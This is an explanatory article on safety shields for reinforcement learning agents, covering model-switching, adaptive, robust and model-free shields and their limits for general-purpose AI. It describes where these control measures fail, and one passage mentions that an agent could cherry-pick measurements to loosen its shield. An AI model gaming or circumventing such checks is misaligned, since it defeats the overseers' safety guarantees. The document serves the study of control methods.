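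By then the car is already in danger. A monitor helps more if the first unexpected slip happens far from the wall. If the car slides two extra cells at $(20,2)$, it ends up at $(16,2)$, which still leaves plenty of room for the shield to switch to a more cautious model.

Switching models requires having another one ready. Fulton and Platzer therefore start with a finite set of candidate models and let the agent take only actions that are safe under all of them. After each step, they remove the models that are inconsistent with what happened. The shield becomes less restrictive as the set shrinks.

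Suppose a designer knows that a train brakes at either 1 or 0.8 metres per second squared. From 20 metres per second, it needs 200 metres to stop in the first case and 250 in the second. At first the shield must allow 250 metres for stopping. Once the train has braked at 1 metre per second squared, the shield can discard the weaker-brakes model and let the train get 50 metres closer to its stopping point before braking. In one version of the algorithm, the agent prefers actions that help rule out models, so it might brake briefly early in the journey to test its brakes.

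This works only if the models make different predictions. The car's slip model allows every movement that the dry model allows, so a thousand steps without a slip cannot rule out the slip model. Observing a slip would rule out the dry model, but the shield would not permit any more actions because the more restrictive model would remain.

The guarantee relies on one of the candidate models being correct. The correct model stays in the set as long as its monitor accepts every movement the machine makes, so each permitted action is also safe in reality. If the train's brakes deliver 0.7 metres per second squared, both candidates are wrong, and the shield may let the train reach 20 metres per second with 250 metres left, when it needs 286 metres to stop. The monitors would reject both models as soon as the train braked, but the train would still overshoot by about 36 metres.

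At every step, at least one action must also be safe under every remaining model. Suppose another robot is approaching in a corridor, and one model predicts that it will pass on the left while another predicts that it will pass on the right. The moves that are safe under one model may then be unsafe under the other. If stopping is not safe either, the shield cannot allow any action.

Fulton and Platzer build the set of candidate models using what they call verification-preserving model updates. An update changes a model's equations and control conditions together with its safety proof, so the new model also has a valid proof. The new equations can be based on data from earlier runs, and the matching conditions on the controller are then derived logically. Because the updates take a lot of computation, they are easiest to apply before the machine starts operating. They help cover likely errors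 in the original model, but someone still has to think of those errors or have data that reveal them.

### Relaxing the shield as evidence accumulates

Feng and colleagues handle unknown quantities that can take any value in a range, which a short list of candidates represents poorly. They prove safety for a formula that contains bounds on the unknown quantity, and the shield tightens those bounds during operation. The proof requires that tighter bounds never make a safe state unsafe, so the agent's freedom can only grow as the shield learns more.

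In one of their examples, a train runs on a track of unknown slope. At position $x$, the slope changes the train's acceleration by $f(x)$, which is positive when the track runs downhill. The designer knows that $f$ never exceeds $F$ and changes by at most $k$ per metre. The train's sensors give noisy measurements $\omega_i$ of $f(x_i)$ at earlier positions $x_i$. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. For any weights $\lambda_i$ that are at least zero and sum to 1, and that do not depend on the measured values,

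$$f(x) \ \le\ \sum_i \lambda_i\big(\omega_i + k\,|x-x_i|\big) + z_\varepsilon\,\sigma\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

holds with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. Here, $z_\varepsilon$ is the number of standard deviations that a normally distributed quantity exceeds with probability $\varepsilon$. The term $k|x-x_i|$ allows for changes in slope since the measurement. The last term allows for noise and shrinks when the shield averages many measurements.

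Suppose the train brakes at 1 metre per second squared on level track and $F=0.5$. Without measurements, the guaranteed braking rate is only 0.5, so stopping from 20 metres per second takes up to 400 metres. Now suppose the slope is constant ($k=0$), $\sigma=0.1$, and the designer accepts a failure probability of one in a million, for which $z_\varepsilon$ is about 4.75. A single measurement of 0.1 gives an upper bound of 0.575, which is worse than the existing bound of 0.5. If the average of 25 measurements is also 0.1, the bound is about 0.195, which raises the guaranteed braking rate to 0.805 and reduces the maximum stopping distance to about 248 metres.

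Every such estimate uses up part of a fixed safety budget. Feng and colleagues prove that with a total budget of $\varepsilon$, the train stays safe for the whole run with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. When the budget is gone, the shield stops learning and keeps its current bounds, so the risk doesn't grow with every further step. If each training episode has a new budget, however, the budgets add up, and a budget of $10^{-7}$ per episode gives a total risk of up to 0.04 percent over 4,000 episodes.

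The agent can learn when to use the budget and which measurements to combine, but it must choose without seeing the measured values. Otherwise, it could keep only the measurements that make the track look flat. For the same reason, the shield cannot reuse a measurement in a later control cycle.

The theorem also assumes that the equations of motion, $F$, $k$ and the noise distribution are right. Small failure probabilities are very sensitive to the noise distribution. If the true standard deviation is twice the assumed one, the margin of 4.75 standard deviations is only about 2.38, and the chance that a bound fails rises from one in a million to as much as 0.9 percent.

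Feng and colleagues tested their shields in four simulated case studies, one of them under two conditions. The table gives average returns after training and the average number of crashes during the unshielded agent's training.

| Task | No shield | Crashes | Fixed shield | Adaptive shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hill | 8.3 | 110.7 | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| Train on irregular tracks, low noise | 10.0 | 102.7 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
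| Train on smoother tracks, high noise | 9.5 | 94.3 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Robot crossing a river at night | 3.9 | 325.7 | −5.0 | 4.2 |
| Aircraft avoiding an intruder | 6.7 | 987.0 | 4.5 | 6.6 |

No shielded agent crashed during training or testing. The adaptive shield recovered most of the return lost under the fixed shield, and in the last two tasks agents using it did about as well as unshielded agents. In the river task, where the robot isn't given the bridge's location, it learned to approach the river, switch on its lamp and follow the bank until it found the bridge. With the fixed shield, it could not learn the task. In the aircraft task, the shield has to treat an intruder as hostile until there is evidence that the intruder is following the collision-avoidance rules.

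These gains are large, and shielding added at most 15 percent to the training time. But the simulators were built to satisfy the theorem's assumptions, so the lack of crashes is not evidence that those assumptions would hold for a real train.

### Learning the transition probabilities

Sometimes the designer has no equations of motion but can collect data on what each action does. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses such data to build a robust MDP, in which each transition has a range of possible probabilities instead of a single one. The shield assumes the worst probabilities within those ranges.

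They compute the ranges with the Clopper–Pearson method, a standard way to find a confidence interval for a proportion. For example, if an action produced no slips in 1,000 trials, the 95 percent interval for the probability of a slip runs from 0 to 0.37 percent. All of the shield's intervals must be right at once, so each needs a much higher confidence level. With 100,000 possible transitions and an overall confidence of 95 percent, the upper end of this interval rises to about 1.5 percent.

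The shield also works with a risk budget, which is the highest probability of breaking the safety rule that the agent is still allowed. Suppose the budget is 1 percent and the car is one cell from the wall at speed 1. If the car holds its speed, a slip will make it crash, but without a slip it can still stop safely. If the upper limit on the probability of a slip is 0.37 percent, the shield allows the action and reduces the remaining budget. With only 100 trials and no slips, the upper limit is about 3.6 percent. The agent may then hold its speed with a probability of at most about 28 percent and must otherwise brake, because $0.28 \times 3.6$ percent is about 1 percent.

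A hard guarantee would block this action in both cases, since a slip is possible. The new guarantee is weaker in two ways. First, the intervals contain the true probabilities only with a chosen confidence, such as 95 percent. Second, even if they do, the agent may still break the safety rule with probability up to $p$ over the whole run. With 95 percent confidence and $p=1$ percent, the chance of a violation in one run, accounting for randomness in both the data and the run, can be almost 6 percent. Repeating the run does not average out errors in the intervals, because a wrong interval stays wrong every time the agent uses it.

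The data also cannot prove that a transition never happens. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues deal with this by assuming either that the designer knows which transitions are possible or that every possible transition has some minimum probability. If that minimum is 1 percent, it takes 368 trials without a slip to rule out slipping with the 95 percent interval. If it is 0.01 percent, it takes almost 37,000. The method therefore needs prior knowledge about rare events, which are the hardest to learn about from data.

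They tested the shield on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs and the game *Pacman*, using between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action. They compared it with a shield that treated the observed frequencies as the true probabilities. With small and moderate samples, that shield often failed to meet the required safety level, even though its agents earned high rewards. The robust shields met the required level in every test where the method could construct one. In a slippery version of *Pacman*, too few samples made the ranges so wide that no shield could meet the requirement. As the samples grew, the agents' rewards approached those of agents whose shield used the true probabilities.

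Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, which is enough to expose a shield that fails often but too few to confirm a violation rate of 1 percent. A bigger practical problem is that the method needs samples for every state and action, including the dangerous ones. The researchers drew these samples from a simulator, which may not match the real machine. Collecting them on the real machine could cause the crashes that the shield is meant to prevent.

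In *ProSh*, which needs no model, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues train a neural network to estimate the lowest future cost that the agent can achieve after each action. The shield gives the agent a cost budget and mixes in the action with the lowest estimated cost whenever the policy would exceed it. If the network's largest error is $\Delta_b$, the budget is $x_0$ and the discount factor for costs is $\gamma_c$, the expected total cost is at most

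$$x_0 + \frac{2\Delta_b}{1-\gamma_c},$$

provided that the budget is large enough for the starting state. With $\gamma_c=0.99$, an error of just 0.05 adds 10 to the bound. The designer usually doesn't know the largest error over all states and actions, especially early in training, so the formula gives little assurance when the agent is most likely to make mistakes.

The bound also covers only the average cost. In an example from the paper, the limit is 0.5, and the best permitted policy chooses a route that exceeds it in half of all runs. This may be acceptable if the cost is wear on a motor, but not if it is a collision with a person.

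In tests on six simulated tasks, ProSh kept costs below the limit throughout on two running tasks and after a few steps on two circling tasks. On two tasks with hazards on the way to a goal, the average cost stayed below the limit, but the spread across the three runs extended above it. One competing method was safer on these two tasks but earned very little reward. ProSh is useful when the designer has no model and can tolerate some violations, but it does not replace a hard guarantee.

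### Errors in perception

Krasowski and colleagues require errors in the observed state to stay within known bounds, and this requirement remains even with better estimates of the machine's behaviour. The adaptive train shield allows for noise in its slope measurements, but it needs the train's exact position and speed. The robust shield likewise needs the system's current state in its model.

Bounded errors are manageable. If the sensor can be off by one cell, the car may hold speed 2 under the one-cell slip model only when the sensor shows at least six cells instead of five. Liu and colleagues' fitting method can also account for errors in the estimated starting state by enlarging its disturbance and measurement sets. More accurate estimates make these sets smaller, which restricts the agent less.

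Margins do not help with the misclassified objects that Könighofer and colleagues warn about, because the shield adds no margin around an object that is missing from its list. The shield can treat areas hidden from the sensors as occupied, but this does not help if a pedestrian is in clear view of the camera and the software classifies her as part of the road. A hard guarantee would require a proof that the perception system never makes such an error under the permitted conditions. Without that proof, the designer can at best combine the shield's guarantee with a measured error rate for the perception system, which makes the overall guarantee probabilistic.

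### General-purpose AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes a similar structure for AI systems in general, with a world model that describes the effects of the system's actions, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the system against both. A train's world model can be a few equations, but the model for an AI agent that writes emails and runs programs would have to include how people and other software respond. A model that allowed every possible response to an email would include a harmful one for almost any message, so the shield would block nearly everything. A narrower model might leave out the response that causes the harm. Krasowski and colleagues' condition that provably safe methods require a conformant model therefore rules out a hard guarantee for most open-ended tasks today. Writing the specification is just as difficult,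 because nobody has a formal definition of "harm" that covers these tasks.

The remedies in this section do not easily close that gap. Confidence intervals need many observations of the same action in the same state, but an agent with open-ended tasks rarely faces the same situation twice. Keeping several candidate models helps only if one of them is right.

Shields are more promising for narrow parts of such an agent's work. A payment system could enforce a limit of \$100 a day no matter which payments the agent chose. The rule would need to track the day's total, since a limit on each payment alone would allow fifty payments of \$99. This would guarantee that the agent stayed within the spending limit, but not that it bought nothing dangerous.
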